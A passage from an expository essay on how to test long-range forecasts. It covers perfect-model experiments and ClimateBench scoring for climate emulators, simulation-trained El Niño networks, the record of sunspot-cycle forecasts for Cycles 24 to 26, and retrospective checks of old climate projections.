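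The IPCC's 2021 report relied on emulators calibrated to the observed record to project global warming. According to Nayak and colleagues (2025), nobody had robustly evaluated how accurately those emulators forecast future warming. Their test instead calibrates the emulators to histories simulated by four climate models.

### The limit that chance sets

Even a perfect method would make errors in these experiments, because two runs of one model that start from slightly different atmospheric states soon have different weather and later different El Niños. Suppose the temperature in each run is the forced response plus internal variability with variance σ². A forecaster who knew the forced response exactly would still have an average squared error of σ². Using one run to forecast the other gives 2σ², because each run has its own internal variability, and using the average of N runs gives σ²(1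 + 1/N). Unless a method can predict some of the internal variability from the starting state, its expected squared error is at least σ², or at least 2σ² if it produces a single realistic run.

Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023), in *ACE*, tested a neural network that imitates the atmospheric part of a US weather model. They ran the physical model eleven times for ten years each, trained the network on ten of the runs and kept the eleventh for validation. They compared the physical runs with one another to estimate the error that even a perfect imitation would have, and judged the network against this limit. As a baseline, they also ran the physical model at half the resolution, which is how modelers usually save computer time. The network's ten-year averages were more accurate than the coarse model's for 41 of 44 variables.

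The experiment also showed that a short test reveals little about long-range accuracy. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained five copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were about equally accurate at forecasting six hours ahead, which they were trained to do, but their errors in ten-year averages differed by up to a factor of four. The published results come from the copy that did best in a ten-year forecast, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

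Simulation also supplied enough data for training. A network trained on 10 simulated years overfitted in the stratosphere, where the air changes slowly, but one trained on 100 years did not. The physical model simulated each year in less than eight hours. However, the simulated years all had the same greenhouse gas levels and the same yearly cycle of sea temperatures. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues gave the network realistic sea temperatures for 1990 to 2020, some of them warmer than any it had trained on, its air temperatures near the ground averaged 0.27 °C too low.

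### Three tiers of tests

A forecast for 2050 requires this kind of extrapolation to an unfamiliar climate. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of tests for models that predict how regional temperature and rainfall in 2050 will differ from those of 1995–2014 on a given emissions path. It uses 2050 partly because by then, for many regions, differences between models are a larger source of uncertainty than natural swings or the choice of emissions path. The tests are open to physical models, machine-learned models and mixtures of the two.

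Tier I consists of physical checks that a model must pass before it gets a score. In a long simulation without outside changes, the energy entering and leaving the planet must balance to within 0.5 watts per square meter, and rainfall must match evaporation. When carbon dioxide quadruples, land must warm more than ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. A machine-learned model could fail any of these checks and still reproduce recent temperatures. Physical models also fail some of them. Of the 60 CMIP6 models that Watson-Parris and colleagues examined, only seven had published data for every required check.

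Tier II scores models on observations from 2015 onward. The CMIP6 historical simulations end in 2014, and modelers tuned them to earlier data, so the years since are out-of-sample for that whole generation of models. Developers of machine-learned models must also end their training data in 2014. The reserved years contain nearly a third of all warming so far, but they are a clean test only until modelers start to use them. Next-generation models tuned to observations from these years will be marked with an asterisk.

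Tier III tests models on climates unlike the present. It includes ancient climates and, for machine-learned models, perfect-model experiments on three physical models. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, is about 5.2 °C in CESM2, 3.6 °C in MPI-ESM and 2.3 °C in GISS ModelE2. Watson-Parris and colleagues point out that a method could succeed on one model by luck but is much less likely to do so on several, yet they require only the CESM2 test and leave the other two optional. The optional tests matter a great deal because a method that always forecasts strong warming, regardless of the data, might pass the required one.

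### Scoring a set of runs

Each entrant in Tier II supplies at least three runs, and preferably ten. The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that compares a whole set of runs with one observation. For M runs with values x₁ to x_M and an observation y, the "fair" version is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|x_m − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ|x_m − x_n|.

The first sum covers all the runs and the second covers every ordered pair of different runs. Lower scores are better. Suppose three runs give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 °C of warming and the observed warming is 1.1 °C. The runs miss by 0.133 °C on average, and subtracting the second term, 0.100, gives a score of 0.033. Three runs that all gave 1.0 °C would miss by only 0.1 °C, but they would score 0.1 because they have no spread to subtract. Exaggerating the spread doesn't help a forecaster, because more widely spread runs also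 miss by more on average. The usual version of the score has M² in place of M(M − 1), which penalizes small sets of runs and would give 0.067 in this example.

Watson-Parris and colleagues turn the CRPS into a skill score, where a positive value means a forecast did better than the median CMIP6 model. For global air temperature, individual models scored from −2.6 to 0.7. A forecast that repeated the 1985–2014 average scored between about −1.5 and −1.8 on the surface temperature measures. A method much simpler than the physical models scored 0.3 to 0.4. It calculates global warming from an energy balance calibrated to data up to 2014, then spreads it over the map in a fixed pattern taken from the CMIP6 average.

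These rankings are provisional. The air temperature scores use data only up to 2022, so they rest on eight yearly values and exclude the three exceptionally warm years that followed. Three models, including the Canadian CanESM5, did badly because they warmed too fast, and the later years may improve their scores. The simulations also leave out a 2020 cut in the sulfur content of ship fuel and a 2022 volcanic eruption that put water vapor into the stratosphere. A model that responds correctly to such changes could still miss the observed temperature because its inputs didn't include them.

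### Two explanations for the same warming

The reserved years are useful because at least two explanations fit the record up to 2014 well. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, small particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Scientists know the warming influence of the gases much better than the cooling influence of the aerosols, so a very sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling could have warmed by the same amount as a less sensitive climate with weak aerosol cooling.

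Suppose that by 2014 greenhouse gases were adding 3 watts per square meter of heating and aerosols were removing either 0.5 or 1.5, leaving a net heating of 2.5 or 1.5 watts. If the world had warmed by 1 °C, each watt must have produced either 0.40 or 0.67 °C. Suppose also that greenhouse heating grows to 3.5 watts by 2024 and 4.5 by 2050, while cleaner air reduces the aerosol cooling by a fifth and then by half.

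| Total warming by | Weak aerosol cooling, low sensitivity | Strong aerosol cooling, high sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.00 °C | 1.00 °C |
| 2024 | 1.24 °C | 1.53 °C |
| 2050 | 1.70 °C | 2.50 °C |

Both explanations fit the past perfectly, but one implies 0.7 °C of further warming by 2050 and the other implies 1.5 °C. The extra decade separates them because greenhouse heating grows and aerosol cooling shrinks, and both changes reveal the difference in sensitivity.

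The two may also go together for a physical reason. Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025) traced part of the link to how efficiently clouds turn their water into rain, which affects their response both to aerosols and to warming. They found that the link makes it easier for models to match the historical record and harder to narrow forecasts of future temperature.

Watson-Parris and colleagues measured how much the reserved years help in a perfect-model experiment, where a simulation from the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM stood in for the real world. They used an approach that Watson-Parris had outlined in *Integrating Bottom-Up Process-Based Constraints with Top-Down Energetic Constraints of Historic Warming* (2025). They fitted a much simpler climate model, FaIR, to the simulation's global temperature, treating climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling as unknown. They used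 Bayesian updating to give more weight to the combinations of these two values that better matched the simulated record.

With the record ending in 2014, many combinations remained plausible, and the forecasts of warming by the 2040s were spread over almost 1 °C. Adding the years 2015 to 2025 moved the center of those forecasts to the Norwegian model's true forced response and cut their variance by 42 to 54 percent in the three runs tested. Their standard deviation, the square root of variance, fell by only about 24 to 32 percent, so a range of 1 °C would shrink to roughly 0.7 °C.

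Almost all of this information came from the average temperature of the new years compared with the earlier record, and hardly any from the trend within them. Under the two explanations in the table, warming rates from 2014 differ by 0.029 °C a year, so average temperatures over 2015–2025 differ by about 0.18 °C. If natural swings have a standard deviation of 0.15 °C and are independent from year to year, the standard error of an eleven-year average is 0.045 °C, and the averages are almost four standard errors apart. The standard error of an eleven-year trend is 0.014 °C a year, so the trends are only two standard errors apart. An El Niño near either end of the period can also tilt the trend while changing the average much less.

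The experiment is favorable to the method in several ways. Watson-Parris and colleagues fixed how fast the climate responds, and treated statistics that share a baseline period as independent, which they say probably overstates the gain modestly. All three runs also came from one model with one sensitivity, and Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) found in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* that some sensitivities are much harder to learn than others.

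Bauer and colleagues simulated future observations of temperature and ocean heat to test how quickly they would reduce uncertainty. When the true equilibrium sensitivity was 3 °C, observations from 2020 to 2050 cut the 5–95 percent range for warming in 2100 from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. But when the true value was about 5 °C, the estimate of sensitivity was still off by 16 percent at the end of the century, with a range of 2.9 °C. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, so this century's temperatures contain little information about the slow part of the response. The transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1 percent a year, was easy to learn in every case. This supports ClimateBench's choice to target 2050 rather than the eventual warming. However, Bauer and colleagues used the same simple model to generate the observations and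 to fit them, so the real climate could be harder to learn.

### Why one number can reject a model but not rank it

Watson-Parris and colleagues refuse to rank models by how closely they match the average temperature since 2015, even though that average is very informative about 2050. They refuse because the real world has produced only one such average, and chance affected it.

Suppose natural swings in an eleven-year average temperature have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. One model has exactly the right forced warming, and another is 0.1 °C too warm. The second model comes closer to the observed average whenever the swing is above +0.05 °C, which happens 31 percent of the time. If a model is 0.4 °C too warm, the observed average will typically be four standard deviations from its prediction, which is too far for natural swings to plausibly explain.

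The CRPS has the same weakness with one observation. If the outcome matches the middle of three evenly spaced runs, the score is zero whether the runs are 0.1 °C or 1 °C apart. Averaging the score over many observations would reveal the wrong spread. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore rank models only on quantities with many values, such as yearly series and maps, and report wide error ranges even for those. They use the single average to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming.

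Flagging a model also requires a good estimate of its natural swings. If a test only checks whether the observation lies outside all N runs, its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/(N + 1). That minimum is 0.5 for three runs, and reaching 0.05 takes 39. Watson-Parris and colleagues avoid this limit by also sampling swings from long simulations without outside changes. But a model with exaggerated swings is hard to reject, which is one reason they don't use the consistency test as a score. They call the link between a model's recent scores and its accuracy for 2050 a working hypothesis, which only further observations can test.

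### Learning El Niño from simulated centuries

El Niño forecasters use simulations more for training than for testing. The tropical Pacific swings between warm El Niño and cool La Niña conditions every two to seven years, so 34 years of observations contain only five to 17 cycles. A neural network with many adjustable parameters can easily memorize that many cycles.

To forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), Ham, Kim and Luo trained a neural network on simulations and then adjusted it to real data (*Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, 2019). The simulations came from 21 climate models, and the real data came from a reconstruction of the ocean for 1871 to 1973 (*Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts*, 2026). They tested the network on 1984 to 2017. The ten-year gap made it unlikely that slowly changing ocean conditions carried over from the training period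 to the test period. The network outperformed the best physical models in forecasts more than six months ahead, and the correlation between its forecasts and the observed temperature index stayed above 0.5 up to 17 months ahead. A correlation of 0.5 means that the forecasts account for a quarter of the variance, so they were useful but far from exact.

Later researchers relied on simulation even more. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) trained a network on more than 1,500 years of data from 18 climate models' simulations of 2015 to 2100. The researchers used observations from 1958 to 1978 to choose among versions of the network and observations from 1980 to 2021 to test it. Simulations of the future could help forecast the past because the researchers had removed the long-term trends, leaving the El Niño cycle. *Data-driven global ocean model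 resolving ocean-atmosphere coupling dynamics* (2025) trained its network on about 330 years of data from two simulations by a single climate model, then adjusted it to observations from 2014 to 2023.

Simulated data may not be necessary, though. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) reports skillful forecasts up to two years ahead from satellite-era data alone, and warns that networks trained on simulations can inherit the simulations' biases. The comparison isn't direct, because these forecasts cover only the phase of the cycle, which is easier to predict than the temperature itself.

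El Niño forecasters can use real events to find out which approach is better. If a network learned something false about the Pacific from simulations, its forecasts for the test years would be less accurate. A method that learns about 2050 from simulations and is then tested on simulated versions of 2050 lacks this check against real events.

### Errors that simulations share

A method must therefore pass a perfect-model experiment to be trusted, but passing is not enough. Failure counts against a method because it had complete, error-free data from the simulated world's own history to learn from. Success shows that the method works in worlds like the simulated ones, but the real climate may differ from all of them in the same way.

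Satellites measure how much more energy the Earth absorbs than it emits, and this imbalance grew between 2015 and 2024. Every CMIP6 model that Watson-Parris and colleagues scored produced only about half of the observed increase. A method could therefore pass a perfect-model experiment on each of these models without being tested on a world where the imbalance grows as fast as it really has. This shortfall may matter for long-range forecasts, since Myhre, in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, argues that the observed trend may count against models with low sensitivity.

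Using many models also doesn't provide many separate tests, because their errors are correlated. By the earlier formula for correlated series, 24 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about three independent ones.

Tuning creates another problem. Physical models can't calculate every cloud or ocean eddy, so modelers approximate them with relations fitted to limited observations. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that models increasingly risk overfitting the present climate as they become more complex. Modelers who know how much the world warmed in the twentieth century may, deliberately or not, end up with a combination of sensitivity and aerosol cooling that reproduces it. If so, a model's agreement with that warming is weak evidence, for the same reason that the 1934 earthquake could not test the Parkfield model.

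### Seasons and ancient climates

To find errors that all the simulations share, researchers need real climates that differ from recent decades, and the seasons provide some. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) proposes testing climate emulators on how well they carry over from one season to another, because the difference between seasons is large, well observed and governed by many of the same processes as long-term warming. Across climate models, some features of the seasonal cycle correlate with future warming, and researchers use these correlations to narrow the range of their forecasts. Watson-Parris and colleagues include seasonal tests too, but note that scientists still debate whether such correlations hold from one generation of models to the next.

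Ancient climates involve larger and longer-lasting changes. Tier III uses three periods, which scientists reconstruct from indirect evidence such as pollen and ocean sediment chemistry. The Last Glacial Maximum, 21,000 years ago, was about 5 to 7 °C colder than today. The Last Interglacial, 127,000 years ago, was about 0.5 °C warmer than preindustrial times. The Mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, was about as warm as preindustrial times but had a much wetter Sahara. Watson-Parris and colleagues exclude periods more than 800,000 years old because nobody knows the greenhouse gas levels and Earth's orbit of those times accurately enough.

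The glacial test is the only required one of the three, because it can reveal that a model is too sensitive. Carbon dioxide was at about 190 parts per million, compared with 284 before industrialization. Its heating effect varies with the logarithm of its concentration, so the lower level cools the planet 58 percent as much as a doubling would warm it (ln(284/190)/ln 2 = 0.58). In a model with a sensitivity of 5.2 °C, that alone produces about 3.0 °C of cooling, compared with 1.3 °C in a model with a sensitivity of 2.3 °C. The great ice sheets cooled the planet further, and an overly sensitive model exaggerates that cooling too. Glacial simulations helped researchers trace the high sensitivity of CESM2 to flaws in how it represents fine-scale cloud physics.

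The reconstructed glacial temperature is uncertain by about 2 °C, which is roughly how much sensitive and insensitive models differ in their response to carbon dioxide. Three periods are a very small sample, and an ice-covered climate may respond differently from a warming one. Most of the reconstructions are public, so readers have to trust a model's developers when they say they didn't use them to build it.

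Testing models against ancient climates can reveal mistakes that comparing the models with one another would miss. During the Mid-Holocene, a stronger summer monsoon brought rain far into the Sahara. Watson-Parris and colleagues ask that a model simulate at least 0.5 mm a day of extra summer rain across North Africa for this period. Successive generations of physical models have consistently underestimated how much wetter the region became.

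## Did physical models improve forecasts of the sunspot cycle?

Solar physicists can check their forecasts about every eleven years, when the number of sunspots peaks, whereas climate modelers must wait until mid-century to check theirs for 2050. Solar physicists used physical models to forecast the two most recent peaks, in 2014 and 2024, so these models have been tested against real outcomes as well as simulated ones. Satellite operators use such forecasts to plan years ahead, because strong cycles bring more solar storms and more drag on satellites.

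### How one cycle produces the next

Sunspots are dark patches where strong magnetic fields break through the Sun's surface. At solar minimum, when spots are scarce, the Sun's large-scale field is strongest near the poles. The equator rotates faster than the poles, which winds the field lines into a much stronger east–west field in the interior. Parts of that field rise to the surface and form pairs of spots with opposite magnetic polarity.

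Most sunspot pairs tilt, with the leading spot closer to the equator. As the spots decay, much of the leading spots' magnetic field cancels with the opposite field from the other hemisphere, while surface flows carry the trailing spots' field toward the pole. There it first cancels the old polar field and then builds a new one in the opposite direction. The Sun's rotation winds this new field around the Sun, which produces the next cycle's spots. Physicists call this process the solar dynamo.

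The simplest way to use this physics is to fit a line relating the polar field at each minimum to the height of the next peak. A surface transport model lets forecasters make predictions before the minimum, because it simulates how magnetic flux from decaying spots reaches the poles. A dynamo model also simulates the Sun's interior, where the polar field turns into the next cycle's spots.

Direct measurements of the Sun's polar magnetic field cover only the last four cycles (Karak, *Solar Cycle Prediction*, 2026). With four pairs of values, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Proxies such as counts of bright points near the poles extend the record to the early twentieth century, but they are less accurate. *Ca II K Polar Network Index of the Sun* (2025) reconstructed the polar field for Cycles 14 to 24 from images in light emitted by calcium. The longer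 record gave an estimated peak sunspot number of 121.6 ± 33.1 for Cycle 25, but the actual peak was 160.8.

The measured fields also give too low a figure. *Prediction of the Solar Polar Fields in 2026* (Wang, Jiang and Luo, 2025) lists the field at each pole at recent minima. The average strength across both poles was 2.98 gauss at the end of Cycle 23 and 3.50 gauss at the end of Cycle 24. If peaks are proportional to the polar field, Cycle 25 should have peaked 18 percent higher than Cycle 24, at 137 instead of 116. The polar field therefore correctly predicted a stronger cycle, but only about half of the increase.

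### Forecasts of Cycles 24 and 25

Karak collected about 100 forecasts of Cycle 24 and more than 130 of Cycle 25. He gives the mean forecast for Cycle 24's peak as 105.9, with a standard deviation of 30.0, and the observed peak as 113.3. By those figures, the average forecast was quite good, though slightly too low. Yet he writes that forecasters had expected a strong cycle and that the outcome differed significantly from the mean.

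A change of units probably explains the contradiction. Solar physicists revised the sunspot number in 2015, and earlier forecasts must be multiplied by about 1.43 to match the new scale. That turns Karak's mean into 151 and his standard deviation into 43. *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions* (Nandy, 2020), which used the revised scale and a somewhat different set of forecasts, reports a mean of 165.4 and a standard deviation of 42.8. Karak therefore seems to have averaged the forecasts in old units and compared them with an outcome in new ones. The forecasts of Cycle 24 were much too high on average, while those of Cycle 25, with a mean of 132.2, were too low.

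These errors are easier to judge against two simple reference forecasts. The National Weather Service's *New experimental forecast will provide more accurate predictions, updated monthly* (2023) gives the average peak of the 24 numbered cycles as 179, or about 182 without Cycle 24. *SC25 maximum in October 2024* (2025), from the Belgian space-weather center STCE, gives the peaks of Cycles 23 and 25. The table compares both reference forecasts with the published ones, using Karak's mean for Cycle 24 after conversion.

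| Forecast | Cycle 24 (peak 116) | Cycle 25 (peak 161) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous cycle | 180 | 116 |
| Average of earlier cycles | 182 | 179 |
| Mean of all forecasts (Karak) | 151 | 132 |
| Mean of physics-based forecasts (Nandy) | 179 | 111 |

For Cycle 24, the physics-based forecasts were on average no better than the references. For Cycle 25, they had the largest error in the table, and their skill against the long-run average was 1 − 50/18, or about −1.8. The long-run average was accurate partly by luck, since it missed this peak by only 18, while peaks over the past century have a standard deviation of 44. Two outcomes are also too few to rank the methods confidently.

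The means also hide differences between physical methods. Karak finds that forecasts based on the polar field were the best for Cycle 24. Their success encouraged other groups, and nearly a fifth of the forecasts for Cycle 25 used the polar field or a model of it. The mean of those forecasts was 121.9, 39 too low.

Karak suggests that some of these forecasters used the polar field before it had finished growing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because his list includes two forecasts made from the field at or near the minimum. One gave 128 ± 10. The other gave 121 ± 4 and missed by ten times its stated error. He also suggests that the measurements were poor, because telescopes near Earth see the poles only at a steep angle, and that the models left out some physics, such as changes in the flow that carries flux toward the poles. A 2019 forecast that included a correction for this flow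 gave 139 ± 16. It was closer than most, but one better forecast among so many is weak evidence for the correction.

Methods without physics did not do well either. Some forecasters extrapolated the decline in peaks since Cycle 21. In 2009, De Jager and Duhau announced that the Sun was entering a period of low activity that would last at least 60 to 100 years (Kleeorin, Kuzanyan and colleagues, 2024, *Forecast of solar activity based on mean-field dynamo model and neural network*). The next cycle was stronger than the one before it. The 36 machine-learning forecasts of Cycle 25 in Karak's collection averaged 133.

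That mean is slightly closer to the outcome than the polar-field mean, but the comparison is unfair to the physical models. Machine-learned forecasts improved only after the cycle had been rising for a few years, and a forecast issued in 2023 had a much shorter horizon than one issued in 2018. A fair ranking would compare forecasts issued at the same time.

### Can a dynamo model predict anything?

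Two teams published dynamo forecasts of Cycle 24, Dikpati and colleagues in 2006 and Choudhuri and colleagues in 2007. Kleeorin and colleagues note that the teams started from similar assumptions but predicted peaks that differed by more than a factor of two. Nandy gives the physics-based forecasts a mean of 179.4 and a standard deviation of 63.4. If he averaged only these two forecasts, they were about 243 and 116, and the lower one almost exactly matched the observed peak.

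According to Nandy, the teams disagreed about what moves magnetic field through the Sun's interior. If turbulence spreads it quickly, only the latest polar field affects the next cycle, but if a slow circulation carries most of it, older fields matter too. Nobody could observe which was true. The official panel, run by NOAA and NASA, first forecast a strong cycle, then changed its forecast to a weak one after the cycle had begun.

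Before the outcome was known, Bushby and Tobias (2007) argued in *On Predicting the Solar Cycle using Mean-Field Models* that no model of this kind could make a meaningful forecast. Mean-field models replace the Sun's turbulence with a few coefficients that describe its average effect, and physicists did not know these coefficients even to within a factor of ten. Cycles might differ in strength because of chance or chaos, and Bushby and Tobias tested a model of each.

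In the first model, the lower boundary of the circulation shifted randomly by up to 0.5 percent of the Sun's radius. Peak heights then varied considerably, with no visible relation between the height of one peak and the next.

The second model had no random element, but its equations were chaotic. In a perfect-model experiment, Bushby and Tobias treated one run of it as the Sun and tried to predict that run with an exact copy started from a slightly different state. The copy stayed close for a couple of cycles and then diverged. They next changed one coefficient by 5 percent. Even after they adjusted the altered model to match six past cycles in one test and nine in another, it could still get the next cycle badly wrong. Dikpati's team had cited their model's match to eight past cycles as support, but Bushby and Tobias thought such a match was easy to achieve with enough adjustable parameters.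 A purely statistical method forecast the next peak reasonably well by looking for similar stretches in about 50 earlier cycles.

Nandy replies that Bushby and Tobias generalized too far, because a system that is unpredictable over many cycles may still be predictable over one. The physics of the polar field supports this, since most of the randomness enters while decaying spots are building the field, and the later winding of that field is much more regular. Bushby and Tobias compared each peak with the next, an interval that includes the random stage. A forecast based on the polar field measured at minimum starts after that stage, so the lack of correlation between peaks does not rule out a useful forecast.

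They also doubted that the surface field matters much, since only 5 to 10 percent of the Sun's magnetic flux reaches the surface. Karak cites a later calculation that answers this doubt fairly well. Combining the observed polar field with the observed rotation produced about as much east–west flux as observations imply.

Their warning about tuning has held up better. When researchers applied the method behind the successful 2007 forecast to Cycle 25, they got 126.

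In 2020, Nandy took the agreement among four physics-based forecasts of Cycle 25 as a sign of progress in understanding the Sun. The forecasts gave peaks of 110, 125, 118 and 89, with a standard deviation of only 13.5. The actual peak was 50 above their mean, almost four times that standard deviation. The four teams had relied on the same mechanism and on observations of the same declining cycle, so they could easily make the same error.

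### The official forecast and its replacement

In December 2019, an international panel convened by NOAA, NASA and a network of space-weather services forecast that Cycle 25 would peak at a smoothed sunspot number of 115 in July 2025. The number peaked at 160.8 in October 2024, according to STCE, which describes the figure as provisional. The panel's forecast was about 46 too low and put the peak nine months too late.

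By October 2023, NOAA had concluded that its customers could no longer rely on the panel's forecast, which had no provision for updates. It introduced a monthly forecast that contains no dynamo. Miesch (2024), in *Solar Cycle Progression Updated Prediction (Experimental)*, describes the method, which fits the sunspot numbers so far to the curve

f(t) = A(t − t₀)³ / (exp[(t − t₀)²/b²] − c).

Here t is time in months, t₀ sets the start of the cycle and A largely sets its height. The curve is lopsided because cycles usually take four or five years to rise and six or seven to fall. NOAA fits only A and t₀, because fitting b and c as well would be unreliable early in a cycle. It fixes c at 0.42 and calculates b as 15.6 + 8.18A^(−1/4). A larger A makes b smaller, so larger cycles rise faster, as they have in the past. Once a cycle has been rising for about three years, forecasters can tell a good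 deal about its peak from how steeply it has risen.

To estimate the error ranges, Miesch applied the method to Cycles 6 to 24, forecasting from the same point in each cycle and measuring how far the rest of the cycle departed from the forecast. NOAA's first published forecast was for a peak of 137 to 173 between January and October 2024. The actual peak fell within both ranges, though its date was only just inside. The range for the height runs from the typical overestimate to the typical underestimate, so about half of past cycles would have fallen outside it. One success is therefore only mild evidence that the ranges are right. The central forecast of 154 was more impressive, with an error of 7. Miesch lists two rival forecasts from 2023, one of 184 ± 17 and the other of 134 ± 8.

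The hindcasts were not fully out-of-sample. Three years into Cycle 24, the fitted curve was far too high because activity had risen sharply in 2011. Miesch therefore averaged each forecast with one that ignored the latest nine months of data. He chose nine months after comparing it with six and twelve on the same 19 cycles used for the error bands. The formula for b also draws on the shapes of past cycles, including some later than most of those being hindcast.

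The damage is probably small. Miesch found that the three intervals performed about equally well and that averaging made little difference after the first few years. Cycle 25 was also a fairer test, since most of the data NOAA used to choose the method came from earlier cycles. The 19 cycles still give only a rough idea of the likely error, particularly because NOAA calculates the errors for overestimates and underestimates separately, using about half the cycles for each.

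Dynamo models may still help at such short horizons. Kleeorin and colleagues forecast the sunspot number 1 to 18 months ahead by using a dynamo model to generate its approximate course, then correcting that with a neural network and the latest observations. They report small errors in several years of practical use. The dynamo model alone has a correlation above 0.85 with past cycles, but this is less convincing because they chose its parameters by comparing it with all the sunspot data since 1750.

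### How early a forecast can mean anything

Physics did little to make the Cycle 25 forecasts more accurate, but it gives a reason to think the Sun's memory lasts about one cycle. A few unusual groups of spots can change the polar field considerably. Spots near the equator contribute more than spots at high latitudes, and the tilt of each pair also matters. Karak reports that about 10 percent of pairs have the wrong polarity and about 30 percent tilt the wrong way, and both kinds weaken the new polar field. Nobody can predict these details before the spots appear.

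A strong cycle need not lead to another strong one. Strong cycles produce more spots, but at higher latitudes and with smaller tilts, so each spot adds less to the polar field.

The observed record is consistent with this account. Using proxies for Cycles 15 to 22 and direct measurements after that, Karak found that the polar field at the end of a cycle was related to the next peak but not significantly to the peaks after it. Ten cycles or fewer are too few to reveal a weak relation, so the case for a short memory also depends on simulations. In some of them, though, a little memory lasts beyond one cycle when the dynamo is only just strong enough to sustain itself. Karak thinks the Sun may be in that state but considers the remaining memory too weak to be useful.

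This limits how early anyone can forecast a peak. Roughly the first half of a cycle's spots cancel the old polar field, and only the later ones build the new field. Karak concludes that a forecast made before the previous cycle's maximum is "meaningless". For Cycle 25, that rules out any forecast published before April 2014. Nandy lists one from 1983, which predicted a peak of 121 in 2028. The predicted height was as close to the actual height as the average polar-field forecast was, but by Karak's reasoning this was luck.

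Information about the next cycle builds up gradually after the maximum. Karak and his co-workers found that the polar field begins to correlate with the next peak about four years after the field reverses, which is two or three years before the minimum. They later based forecasts on the field's growth between one and three years after the reversal. For Cycle 25, this method needed data only up to 2016 and predicted a peak of 137 ± 23. But they published that forecast in 2022, when the cycle was already rising, so it was partly a hindcast.

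### Cycle 26

The Sun has passed the maximum of Cycle 25, so forecasts of Cycle 26 are starting to be informative. In December 2025, Wang, Jiang and Luo forecast that the northern polar field would become exceptionally weak by March 2026, and they raised concerns about the strength of the next cycle. Their forecast covered only a year. Flux from new spots takes one to two years to reach the poles, so over that period they could simulate the polar field without guessing where new spots would appear. They had tested the method on 2023–2024, but they had tuned its flow to observations that included those years.

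Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in July that the northern field had weakened, in *The recent anomalously weak polar field does not imply a weak field*. Several of them had also worked on the first paper, but they now forecast a stronger polar field at the coming minimum than at the last one. Their central forecast for the peak of Cycle 26 is 158, with an error of 45.

The two papers differ over the cause of the weakening. The first attributed it partly to spots with abnormal polarity, which would leave a lasting deficit. The second attributed it to large groups of spots that emerged at fairly high latitudes with normal tilts. In a simulation of only the northern spots from that period, the polar field rose and then fell as the leading polarity arrived, but the spots still added to the new field overall.

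Past cycles also suggest that the polar field's present weakness is a poor guide to its strength at the next minimum. Wang, Jiang and Luo compared the field six years into each of Cycles 21 to 24 with its value at the following minimum. The ratio ranged from 14 to 152 percent. With one pair of values for each pole in each cycle, or eight pairs in all, the correlation is only about 0.2.

The error of 45 comes from 100 simulations with different random spots between 2026 and 2031. It excludes the error in predicting a cycle's peak from the polar field. If that error is about 39, as it was for the average polar-field forecast of Cycle 25, and is independent of the first, the total error is about 60. Even an error of 45 matches the spread of peaks over the past century, so the forecast is no more precise than one based on the long-run average. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 45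 also means there is about a one-in-six chance that Cycle 26 will be no stronger than Cycle 24.

The uncertainty should shrink as more of Cycle 25's spots appear and their flux reaches the poles. Solar physicists can check the polar-field forecast at the next minimum, around 2030 or 2031. They can check the forecast of the peak four or five years later.

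## How did long-range forecasts fare when their dates arrived?

Most old long-range forecasts are harder to check than sunspot forecasts, which give a number and a date that anyone can compare with observatories' ongoing counts. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

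Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody specified what such a machine must do. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to be clearly right or wrong. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check, however. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

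Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities to their forecasts. Getting half of them right is a good result for someone who was 50 percent confident in each, but a bad one for someone who was 90 percent confident. There was also usually no reference forecast to separate hard questions from easy ones. Muehlhauser suspected that many forecasters had little reason to try hard because, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises had gone back to score them.

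### Climate projections since 1970

Climate projections avoid several of these problems because modelers published numbers for global temperature, which several teams measure. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections with the warming that followed, through 2017. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from IPCC reports published between 1990 and 2001. The researchers left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to learn much from.

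A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A wrong projection can come from a wrong model or from wrong inputs. Climate modelers have to assume how fast radiative forcing will grow, which is the extra heating, in watts per square meter, from greenhouse gases and other drivers. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much each model warmed per watt. They fitted a line relating temperature change, ΔT, to the change in human-caused forcing, ΔF, and multiplied its slope by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

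implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF.

Suppose a model projected 0.30 °C of warming per decade because its makers assumed that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square meter per decade. If forcing grew by only 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.20 °C, the projection was 50 percent too high. But the model and the world both warmed by 0.5 °C per watt, which implies 1.85 °C of warming for a doubling of CO2, so the whole error came from the assumed growth in forcing.

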